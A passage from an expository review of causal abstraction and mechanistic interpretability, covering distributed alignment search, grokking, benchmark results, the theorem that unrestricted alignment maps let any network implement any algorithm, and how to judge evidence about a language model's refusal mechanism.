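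The table assumes that nobody has intervened already. If someone has set *B*₂ to 1, setting *B*₁ to 0 must make *D*₂ a constant 0. The new rules therefore depend on the rules already in force. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call a function from old rules to new ones an interventional. In general, interventionals can change a model in any way, but those that come from a translation behave like ordinary interventions. We can set two different variables in either order with the same result, and if we set the same variable twice, only the second setting counts.

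Many people will feel that the second circuit does not really carry out the first circuit's algorithm, since it never compares the second pair by itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard share some of this unease but accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, because the interventions in the table give full control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They consider it a separate question whether the algorithm is a good explanation of what the circuit does. Whether the circuit implements the algorithm also depends on which translations we allow. A rule that allowed only linear translations, such as rotations, would exclude this one, because whether two values are equal is not a linear function of them. Allowing every translation would be far too permissive, because almost any network would then implement any algorithm that gives the same outputs, as Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025.

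### Summaries that are nearly right

Few scientific summaries meet the exact condition. The ideal gas law is useful even though real gases deviate from it. Beckers and colleagues discuss another example, Chalupka and colleagues' model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues started from wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid and looked for a model with one simple variable for wind and one for temperature. One state of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño, but the model predicted the effects of the winds only approximately.

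For an approximate abstraction, we measure how far apart the two sides of the condition are instead of requiring them to be equal. In the version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, we choose a distance between high-level states, a probability for each intervention, and a way to combine the resulting distances into one number, such as averaging them.

One example is a model of addition that uses only multiples of ten. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the abstraction map rounds everything down to the nearest ten. Adding 17 and 25 gives 42, which rounds down to 40. Rounding before adding gives 10 + 20 = 30, which is 10 too low. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. If all 100 pairs of last digits are equally likely, 45 of them produce the error, so the average error is 4.5.

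The same model would score differently on the other measures. It is exactly right 55% of the time, and its worst error is 10. Beckers and colleagues use the worst case, which is safer if a single failure would be serious, because the average can be excellent even when the summary fails completely on a rare intervention.

A common measure for neural networks is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. It measures approximate abstraction using a distance that depends only on whether the outputs agree. The score depends on how we choose the inputs. In the example with two pairs, swapping between inputs whose first pairs both match would change nothing, so including many such swaps would raise the score of a wrong hypothesis.

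### What-if questions and discarded detail

The central condition turns Woodward's account of explanation into a test for summaries. If *H* is an exact transformation of *L*, we can use *H* to correctly answer every what-if question about interventions on its variables, and each of those interventions corresponds to at least one on the detailed system. For example, we can work out from the circuit alone what the network would have output if it had represented the first pair as different. Geiger, Harding and Icard explicitly adopt the interventionist account for this reason. But their definition relates one causal model to another, so applying it to a brain first requires a correct model of the brain. For a neural network, the program already supplies the low-level model.

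The theory also clarifies when we can discard detail. If the first pair differs, it makes no difference to the output whether *h*₁ and *h*₂ are (1, 0) or (0, 1). This is Woodward's conditional irrelevance, with *B*₁ as the coarse variable and the two units as the fine ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect the merging of values to Yablo's pigeon, since we can merge crimson and scarlet into one value and still correctly predict when she pecks.

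The condition does not determine how much detail to discard. Every model is an exact transformation of itself, so the full network meets the condition as well as the circuit does. A model that leaves out *B*₁ and *B*₂ and connects the four inputs directly to the answer also meets it. Rubenstein and colleagues say they have no criterion for choosing among the possible transformations of a model. Weslake wanted to know why the coarser explanation should be better, but the condition only shows that it can be correct.

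The condition also does not prevent the excessive abstraction that Franklin-Hall complained about. We can still merge colour and tickling into one variable that is 1 when either would make the pigeon peck. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' version of constructive abstraction covers only interventions that set every variable in a group, and the merged model predicts pecking correctly under all of them. To exclude the merged variable, we would have to add a requirement such as Strevens's cohesion.

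Recent work has restated the theory using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes by how they combine. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, unify several earlier definitions and distinguish summaries that merge values with the same effects from summaries that merge values affected in the same way by their causes. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, cover more of the earlier definitions and add a stricter one that requires each separate rule of the high-level model to match a piece of the low-level model. They report that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation.

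Even with a definition settled, the most accurate summary may not be the best explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the circuit with two pairs except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer. Strictly speaking, the network implements a more complicated circuit that includes this exception. That circuit predicts every output, but according to it the network is working normally when it gives the wrong answer. We can say that the network has mistaken one object for another only if we use the simpler circuit to explain what it is doing, even though that circuit fits slightly less well.

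## Finding an algorithm inside a trained network

To test whether a trained network carries out an algorithm, researchers usually have to find a suitable change of coordinates before they can group its activations into variables. A common method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

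### Searching for a rotation

Their smallest example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer yes only if both are 1. It has two units,

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and it answers yes if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. When both inputs are 1 the total is 1.88, and otherwise it is at most 1.28, so the network is always right.

The proposed algorithm stores the first input in *V*₁ and the second in *V*₂, then outputs yes if both are 1. Suppose we match *V*₁ with *h*₁ and *V*₂ with *h*₂. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's *V*₁ with the source's. Both variables are now 1, so the algorithm outputs yes. The same replacement in the network changes *h*₁ to 0.60 and leaves *h*₂ at 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network outputs no.

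The matching fails because 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the units hold the two inputs rotated through that angle. We can undo the rotation:

*y*₁ = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ = *x*₁

*y*₂ = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂ = *x*₂

If we rotate both runs, swap *y*₁ and rotate back, the units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers yes. With the rotation, swapping the first variable gives the predicted answer for all 16 combinations of base and source. Without it, the swap gives the predicted answer for 15, but a network that always answered no would have scored 12, so an IIA figure means little unless we know what chance would give.

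In a trained network nobody knows the angle in advance, and there may be hundreds of units to rotate together. DAS searches for the rotation in five steps:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions to give each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out what the output should be after each swap.
3. Starting with a random rotation, rotate the activations from both runs, replace the base's dimensions for the chosen variable with the source's, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
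4. Measure how far the output is from the algorithm's prediction, adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The network's own weights never change.
5. Calculate IIA on pairs that played no part in fitting the rotation.

The number of dimensions also has to be found. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) fits a separate rotation for each candidate number and keeps the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number along with the rotation, which made the method practical for Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. DAS can only test algorithms that someone has already thought of.

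### Same and different in a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on the task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. Each object was a list of random numbers. They trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 units. These networks answered perfectly, even for objects that were not in the training data.

They compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task. The first compares the members of each pair and then compares the results. The second works out only whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the final step. The third merely copies the first object and leaves all the comparing to the final step. With 16 units per layer and eight dimensions per variable, the IIA figures were:

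| Algorithm and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare both pairs, DAS | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Compare the first pair, DAS | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Copy the first object, DAS | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| Compare both pairs, best group of units found by search | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Compare both pairs, units closest to the DAS rotation | 73% | 56% | 48% |

Chance is about 50%. No group of units tested came close to matching the two comparisons, but a rotation of the first layer matched them perfectly. The search through groups covered only blocks of neighbouring units and missed the matching that scored 73%, but that is still far below the rotation's 100%.

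The second algorithm also does well in the first layer, reaching 99% in the larger network. This is consistent with the first algorithm, because a network that compares both pairs also compares the first pair. The scores fall in later layers, perhaps because the network has begun to combine the two comparisons into an answer.

These figures come from the data used to fit the rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with separate test data and found a similar drop by the third layer.

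The dimensions could get a perfect score even if they held the two objects rather than the result of comparing them, because swapping the objects would also swap the result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this by looking for a second rotation that would isolate the first object within the dimensions for the first comparison. That rotation scored 51%, so the network had apparently kept the result of the comparison but not the objects.

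The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, an older language model, which had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". In the ninth layer, DAS found a perfect match for an algorithm that records whether the first word implies the second and whether the sentences contain a negation. But a second rotation isolated the identity of the first word with an IIA of up to 98%. At that layer BERT was storing the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them, which the abstraction map computed.

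### Tests that accept different hypotheses

IIA compares only final outputs. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others proposed in 2022, measures the network's average performance after making only swaps that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. It replaces activations with ones from inputs that give the algorithm's variables the same values, and replaces activations that are unimportant under the hypothesis with ones from random inputs. If performance drops, the hypothesis is incomplete.

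In a third approach, locally consistent abstractions, researchers learn an explicit abstraction map and use it to check each step of the algorithm separately. Running one step of the network and then summarising the result should give the same value as summarising first and then running one step of the algorithm.

The three tests give different results for the hand-built network for the task with two pairs. Suppose somebody falsely claims that its first layer stores all four objects and later layers do all the comparing. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both set every unit in the first layer to 0, so the layer does not record which objects were there.

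The claim still gets an IIA of 100%. The algorithm's one intermediate variable matches the whole layer, and swapping the whole layer makes the network give the source input's answer, as the algorithm predicts. The claim also passes causal scrubbing. Two inputs have the same value for the variable only if they are identical, so the permitted swaps change nothing. But the claim fails the local consistency test, because no map can recover the four objects from a layer that no longer encodes them.

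In other cases, the local consistency check is easier to pass. If a network computes the same quantity twice and averages the copies, an account that mentions only one copy can pass, because every step it describes is correct. It would usually fail the other two tests, because changing one copy changes the average by only half as much.

### Reading an algorithm off the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, started from trained networks rather than from an algorithm. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo a prime such as 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. The networks first memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. Much later, their accuracy on new examples jumped, which is known as grokking.

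The researchers found that the weights and activations varied with the input numbers in regular waves, at only a few frequencies. They worked out that the network was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), does the same for *b*, and combines them using identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

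It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With *k* = 1, the answers on either side of the right one score 0.998. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency, so adding up the scores for several frequencies gives the right answer a clearly higher total than the others. The researchers confirmed the algorithm by removing frequencies from the network and seeing how its performance changed.

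Once researchers knew which parts of the network did the addition, they could follow these parts through training. According to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the main finding was that these parts developed before the jump in accuracy. The network first memorised answers, then gradually built the general algorithm, and finally removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm. Accuracy jumped during this removal, so gradual changes inside the network produced a sudden change in its behaviour.

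Later researchers found that networks also learn other algorithms for this task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can lead to a different mechanism, and simpler, non-transformer networks use many more frequencies. That paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers the variants. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures uses trigonometric identities in the same way as transformers trained on number symbols.

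*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime does so by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Researchers who looked for waves had found every frequency at once, which made multiplication seem to work differently from addition, but they were using the wrong coordinates. If we arrange the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain. A network can therefore look uninterpretable because nobody has tried the right coordinates yet.

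### Results on language models

Nobody has read a whole language model in this way, but researchers have tested proposals about particular tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared several methods on the same models and questions. DAS did best overall. This was partly to be expected, because it was the only method that used the algorithm's predictions to construct its dimensions, while the others could only select from ready-made ones. These are its IIA figures for Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights:

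| Variable | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice in a multiple-choice question | 77% | 91% |
| Letter of the right choice | 94% | 100% |
| Continent of a city | 75% | 83% |
| Country of a city | 58% | 64% |
| Language of a city | 63% | 70% |
| Carried digit when adding two numbers | 54% | 65% |

DAS scores 100% for the letter, but so does swapping every activation at one place in the best layer, since this transplants the finished answer. For the position of the right choice, the same swap reaches only 68%, so DAS's 91% there is better evidence that it has isolated something.

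The carried digit is the variable in the addition method children learn at school. In 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so we carry a 1. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If we replace the first sum's carried digit with the second's, the method gives 32 instead of 42. Llama seldom behaved this way reliably, and Google's smaller Gemma 2 did no better than chance. Either these models do not carry digits, or DAS cannot find the variable that holds the carried digit.

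The benchmark also tested sparse autoencoders, which split activations into large numbers of features like those Anthropic extracted in 2023. Choosing among these features to match the algorithms' variables worked no better than choosing among individual units, though people may still find the features easier to read.

All of these models are small by 2026 standards. Mueller and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly, so the scores concern only how the models reach correct answers.

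It is hard to propose an algorithm for a task as complicated as processing ordinary text. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without specifying it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the task. Then they check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If not, the two networks probably share an algorithm. The test gives a score from 0 to 1.

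Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list, and the other two counted. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

Sun and Toneva then had two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that the two families do this differently. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. But a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

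Similar activations are only indirect evidence of a shared algorithm. *Model Alignment Search* describes a more direct test, using a learned method to transfer a variable from one network to another. In a counting task, researchers could transfer the item count between networks trained from different random initial weights.

### When a variable is not a direction

A rotation can find a variable only if the network encodes it linearly, meaning the variable has its own directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of activations, like 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ in the first example. There is good reason to expect a linear encoding, because every unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum and so can read a linearly encoded variable in one step.

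Researchers have found linear encodings of sentiment, facts, grammar and much else in language models. But as Geiger, Harding and Icard note, this work assumes that any relevant variables are linear, so it was unlikely to reveal exceptions.

The clearest exception comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep updating the same activations. In 2024 Csordás and others trained some to repeat sequences and found what they called onion representations. Each symbol has a direction, and its position in the sequence determines how far the activations move along that direction. If, for illustration, the first position counted for 1, the second for 0.1 and the third for 0.01, the sequence A, B, A would move the activations 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. The network can decode 1.01 as A in the first and third positions. But no rotation can separate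 the first symbol from the third, because both are stored along the same direction, and swapping the value along it between two runs would change both.

Other apparent exceptions are weaker. One group found a non-linear encoding of the board in a network trained on the game Othello, but another later found a linear one. Some features in language models need several dimensions and cannot be split into separate directions, and the angles in modular addition need two, a cosine and a sine. DAS can handle such features because it can give a variable as many dimensions as it needs.

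In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model encoded a variable of an algorithm non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues, who cite some of the same experiments, consider the evidence for non-linear encoding strong. The onion networks prove it can happen, but they are tiny and were trained on an unusual task, so they are weak evidence of how common it is.

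This makes a failed search hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues suggest that Llama might store the carried digit in something like an onion, where DAS would miss it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a follow-up competition in which one team added non-linear functions to DAS. This raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79% but left the carried digit at 65%. Even the improvement is ambiguous, because Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map may find variables that the model does not have. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores with such maps on untrained language models.

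## Why unrestricted matching lets any network implement any algorithm

Philosophers described similar cases long before an untrained network got a perfect score. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind, and in 1992 John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If a system runs a program whenever we can match its states, in order, to the program's states, then everything runs every program. Putnam and Searle used this as an objection to theories that explain the mind as a computation.

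Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun is in a different physical state every minute. We can define A as the rock's state at 12:00 or 12:02, and B as its state at 12:01 or 12:03. The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, as the program does. This method works for any sequence, provided the rock never returns to an earlier state.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the match must cover causes as well as sequences. A computer's memory has parts, and the program determines how each part affects the others. As Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise his view, a physical system runs the program only if it has corresponding parts that affect one another in the same way. The rock fails this test because we treated it as a single object and described only what it happened to do.

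Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise. But Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a theorem Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 brings the problem back in a stronger form.

### Five conditions and a table of answers

The theorem concerns a network and an algorithm that both solve the same task. It assumes that:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can.
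2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible answer can be obtained by setting the activations to suitable values.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

For any algorithm, each layer therefore has an invertible alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

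The small network from the last section that outputs yes only if both inputs are 1 meets all five conditions. Its two units hold a rotated copy of the inputs, and it outputs yes if the units' values add up to more than 1.8. We can also match it with an algorithm that we have no evidence it uses. This algorithm sets a variable *V* to 1 if the inputs are equal and to 0 otherwise, then outputs yes if *V* = 1 and the first input is 1.

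We start by giving each input a serial number and writing it in both of the new coordinates:

| Input | New coordinates | *V* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10, 10 | 1 | No |
| (0, 1) | 20, 20 | 0 | No |
| (1, 0) | 30, 30 | 0 | No |
| (1, 1) | 40, 40 | 1 | Yes |

The first coordinate stands for *V*, so 10 and 40 mean that the inputs are equal. The second is the spare.

We take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, and swap the first coordinate, which gives 10, 30. According to the algorithm, *V* is now 1 and the first input is still 1, so the answer should be yes. Since no input produces this mixture, we can choose which activations it stands for. We pick a pair that adds up to more than 1.8, such as 2 and 1, and the network answers yes.

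Of the 12 mixtures, the output must be yes for three and no for nine, and in each case we can choose from infinitely many unused activations. The resulting map is invertible and gets all 16 combinations of base and source right. But the network takes a weighted sum of its inputs without ever comparing them, and whoever fills in the table does the comparing.

Sutter and colleagues' proof extends this construction to any number of layers and to infinitely many inputs. There are more real numbers than items on any list, so each coordinate can hold a serial number for the layer's entire state. Swaps then create mixed serial numbers, which the map can send to activations that give the desired answer. Small changes in the activations don't alter a clear-cut answer, so there is always a whole region of suitable activations, which is enough for every mixed serial number.

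Of the conditions, real networks are most likely to break the one that forbids losing information. The hand-built network for the task with two pairs breaks it because its first layer does not keep the original objects. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information, if we ignore rounding errors.

### High scores without training

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not whether it can be found from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated distributed alignment search with reversible networks in place of the rotation. These networks are more flexible maps, and their inputs can always be recovered from their outputs.

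On the task with two pairs, rotations had scored worse in later layers. With the flexible maps, however, the algorithm that compares both pairs and the one that compares only the first pair both scored close to 100% in every layer. The flexible maps also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

The next experiment tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was introduced first or second, then names the other person. Only the two larger models ever learn the task, but the algorithm perfectly matched untrained versions of all four. It matched the two smaller models less well after training than before.

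The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task. An untrained model still preserves information about the names and their order, so a flexible map can itself learn the task and make the model produce the right output. In the largest model, one such map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own ability improved.

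In one apparent counterexample, the algorithm that merely copies the first object stayed near 50% on the task with two pairs, even with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had discarded the object's identity, which would have broken a condition of the theorem. They found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million. But inputs that agreed on both comparisons could have almost identical activations, so a map would have to separate points that were extremely close together.

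The maps probably lacked the capacity to do this. A map fitted to only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but a map fitted to 1.28 million could not get above 55% even on the data used to fit it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these experiments as evidence that the maps are "strikingly difficult" to find. That description fits the copying algorithm, but ordinary training found near-perfect maps for the others. The difficulty depends on how much computation the map has to do that the network has not already done.

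Another experiment supports this reading. Sutter and colleagues fitted maps to sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names. The flexible map scored perfectly on the trained model with 410 million weights but failed on the untrained version. The map for the untrained version had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a procedure that worked for any name.

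### Several explanations of one network

Even without elaborate maps, one network can have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They tried two common strategies. One is to find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then work out what the circuit computes. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network.

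Neither strategy gave a unique answer. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises the results, a single network had several circuits that made no errors, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. Larger networks had far more valid explanations.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. This is partly because a network's answer depends on a sum of many contributions. Thirty contributions have over a billion subsets, so some very different subsets will have nearly the same total, and a small difference in the total doesn't change the answer if the right one is well ahead.

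Two circuits may carry out the same algorithm in different places, as the title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests, so they are not always rival explanations. The problem is more serious when the explanations disagree about what the network computes.

A simple network can produce such a disagreement. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but never uses *x*₂. It copies *x*₁ to a middle unit and the middle unit to the output. Suppose we run it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). We propose the model *A* → *B* → *C* and match *A* with *x*₂, *B* with the middle unit and *C* with the output.

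This match passes every test. The model correctly predicts the output on both inputs, and also how the output changes if we overwrite the middle unit. Yet the match implies that *x*₂ drives the output, when in fact only *x*₁ does. On the input (1, 0), the model would predict 0 but the network would output 1.

We could add the condition that the two inputs are always equal. The model's predictions would then all be true, but its explanation of them would still be wrong. As with the sailor's barometer, two things that always go together can only be told apart by changing one without the other. Restricting the alignment map would not help, because this match uses the network's own units without any change of coordinates.

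*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a more realistic version. A network reads images of three handwritten digits, in which the ink is red exactly when the digit is large. Nobody can tell from these images alone whether the network responds to the colour or to the digit. For any explanation an observer chooses, some network fits all the observations, yet the explanation is wrong about at least 36% of the interventions on it. More images of the same kind would not reduce this figure. Interventions solve the problem, but only if the correct explanation is among the 64 the observer started with.

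### Allowing only linear maps

If elaborate maps cause the trouble, one remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This rules out the false match with the network that adds its inputs. Two swaps of *V* show why. In the first, the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), and the algorithm predicts that the answer will change from no to yes. In the second, the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1), and the algorithm predicts a change from yes to no. In both swaps, the source differs from the base only in having 0 instead of 1 as its first input, so under a linear map both must change the network's total by the same amount. But the total has to rise in the first swap and fall in the second, so no linear map can produce both changes.

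Sutter and colleagues also tested linear maps on two networks, each trained to use a different algorithm for the same task. The task presents three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other two pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does, then answers yes if both are true.

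With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored about 100% on both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% on one and 65% on the other. With flexible maps, the wrong algorithm scored almost as well as the correct one, so in this case the linear restriction helped distinguish the two algorithms.

If we allow only linear maps, we may overlook the real algorithm, because linear maps miss anything a network stores in another way, like the onion representations in small recurrent networks. But allowing every map lets us find any algorithm we like. Researchers therefore have to assume how a network stores its variables before their experiments mean much, even though they might hope to learn this from the experiments. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

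Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they may have been computing part of the answer themselves. Neuroscientists use linear maps to compare brains with computer models, and some have argued that these maps are too permissive, while others have argued that they are too restrictive.

### Natural parts

Another way to rule out the rock is to object to its variables. "The state at 12:00 or the state at 12:02" is an unnatural way to describe a rock, as the serial numbers are for a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider requiring variables to be natural, an idea they associate with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. They point out that the interventionist account of explanation includes no such requirement. If we can control a system through a variable and predict the results, interventionism gives no reason to reject the variable for being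 unnatural.

A researcher could decide that certain parts of a network count as natural. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) do something like this with attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information from one word to another. They swap the outputs of whole heads between runs, without fitting a map, and ask how many heads are enough to carry the answer.

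They also prove how much evidence such a claim needs. Let *D* be the information that each intervention provides, on average, for telling the actual network apart from the nearest network in which the claim is false. If α is the acceptable risk of endorsing a false claim, then confirming a true one takes on average at least

ln(1/α) / *D*

interventions. With α = 0.05 and *D* = 0.01, this is about 300. If *D* is zero, no number of interventions will do, because some network in which the claim is false would give exactly the same results.

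He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims of this kind in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. Two models recalled facts perfectly, but one needed two heads and the other needed three. Simple estimates were less reliable. When a claim was false by a narrow margin, an estimate based on 100 prompts wrongly supported it 38% of the time.

These results show that questions about how a network works can have definite answers once we fix the parts and interventions. But we can know that two heads are enough without knowing what they compute. Fixing the parts in advance can also hide an algorithm, as in the network trained on the two-pair task, where only a rotation revealed it.

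The choice of intervention also affects which units appear to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares two ways of disabling the same units in language models, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs. The two methods led to completely different conclusions.

### What the variables represent

Some philosophers would add a theory of representation. On their view, a system computes only if its internal states stand for something, so a variable that records whether two objects are the same must correspond to something in the network that represents sameness. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for representation. The state must carry information about sameness, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to be wrong.

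These criteria don't exclude the false match if we apply them through the map. The first coordinate carries information about whether the inputs are equal because it carries information about everything about the inputs. Changing it changes the answer as though the network were using that information. We could also produce an error by giving it a value from the wrong input.

To exclude such cases, a theory would have to determine what a state represents without relying on the match. This is easiest for states connected directly to the world, such as through a camera or keyboard. In many theories, what an internal state represents depends on its role within the system, which the match was supposed to establish. If every network implements every algorithm, these theories also imply that every network represents whatever the algorithms refer to.

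### Charging for complexity

A more practical proposal is to allow any map but penalize complex ones. The false match needed a separate entry for each of 12 mixtures, whereas a rotation needs only an angle. Complexity also seems to reflect a real property of the networks, since simpler and simpler maps became good enough as Sutter and colleagues trained them.

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute a variable that the network never uses. Researchers tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe along with its errors. Sutter and colleagues say that none of these methods solved the problem. If a linear map scores 90% and a much more complicated one scores 99%, we still need to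 decide how much added complexity a nine-point gain justifies.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes that an algorithm's description of a program should be smaller than some limit that depends on the size of the program. Without a limit, a network's own list of weights would count as an algorithm for it. But this limit does not exclude the false match, in which the algorithm is short and the map is long. Any fair measure has to include the size of both the algorithm and the map, or we can hide the complexity in whichever one we leave out.

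### Accepting that every network implements every algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to accept the theorem. As with the second circuit for the task with two pairs, they hold that a network implements any algorithm we can match to it, however strange the map, and that whether the algorithm explains anything is a separate question. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network in the terms of any suitable algorithm.

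On this account, the strange maps are of no use beyond the cases we have already covered. We usually want to know what a network will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, rather than just explain a fixed set of its answers at one moment. If a child solves the task with two pairs of shapes by comparing the shapes in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. A map that assigns an answer to each mixture of known cases gives us no basis for that kind of prediction.

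This division of labour is sensible, and it is consistent with the result of the test with new names, which the untrained language model failed. Sun and Toneva likewise treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for a network to use an algorithm. But this makes "this network implements that algorithm" a very weak claim. A company could truthfully say that its model implements a safe procedure for approving loans, even though the model would also implement every unsafe procedure that gives the same answers. To learn anything from the claim, we would need to know which maps the company allowed and how well the match held for applicants the company had not used to find it.

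## Judging explanations of a network and whether they hold on new inputs

Language models often refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Suppose researchers say they have found the part of a model that makes it refuse. Whether we should believe them depends on how they found it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use this example to sort evidence about networks by the three rungs of Pearl's ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual.

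### Three kinds of evidence about refusals

Researchers can test for an association by recording one layer's activations on many prompts and checking whether they predict refusal. If P(refusal | activations) differs from P(refusal), refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. An earlier layer might detect dangerous words and separately affect both this layer and the model's answer.

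To intervene on a layer, researchers overwrite its activations and let the later layers run. If the model then refuses more or less often, the layer affects refusals on prompts like the ones tested. The model may have other mechanisms that also produce refusals, so the layer isn't necessarily *the* refusal mechanism. The result also doesn't show that the same change would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

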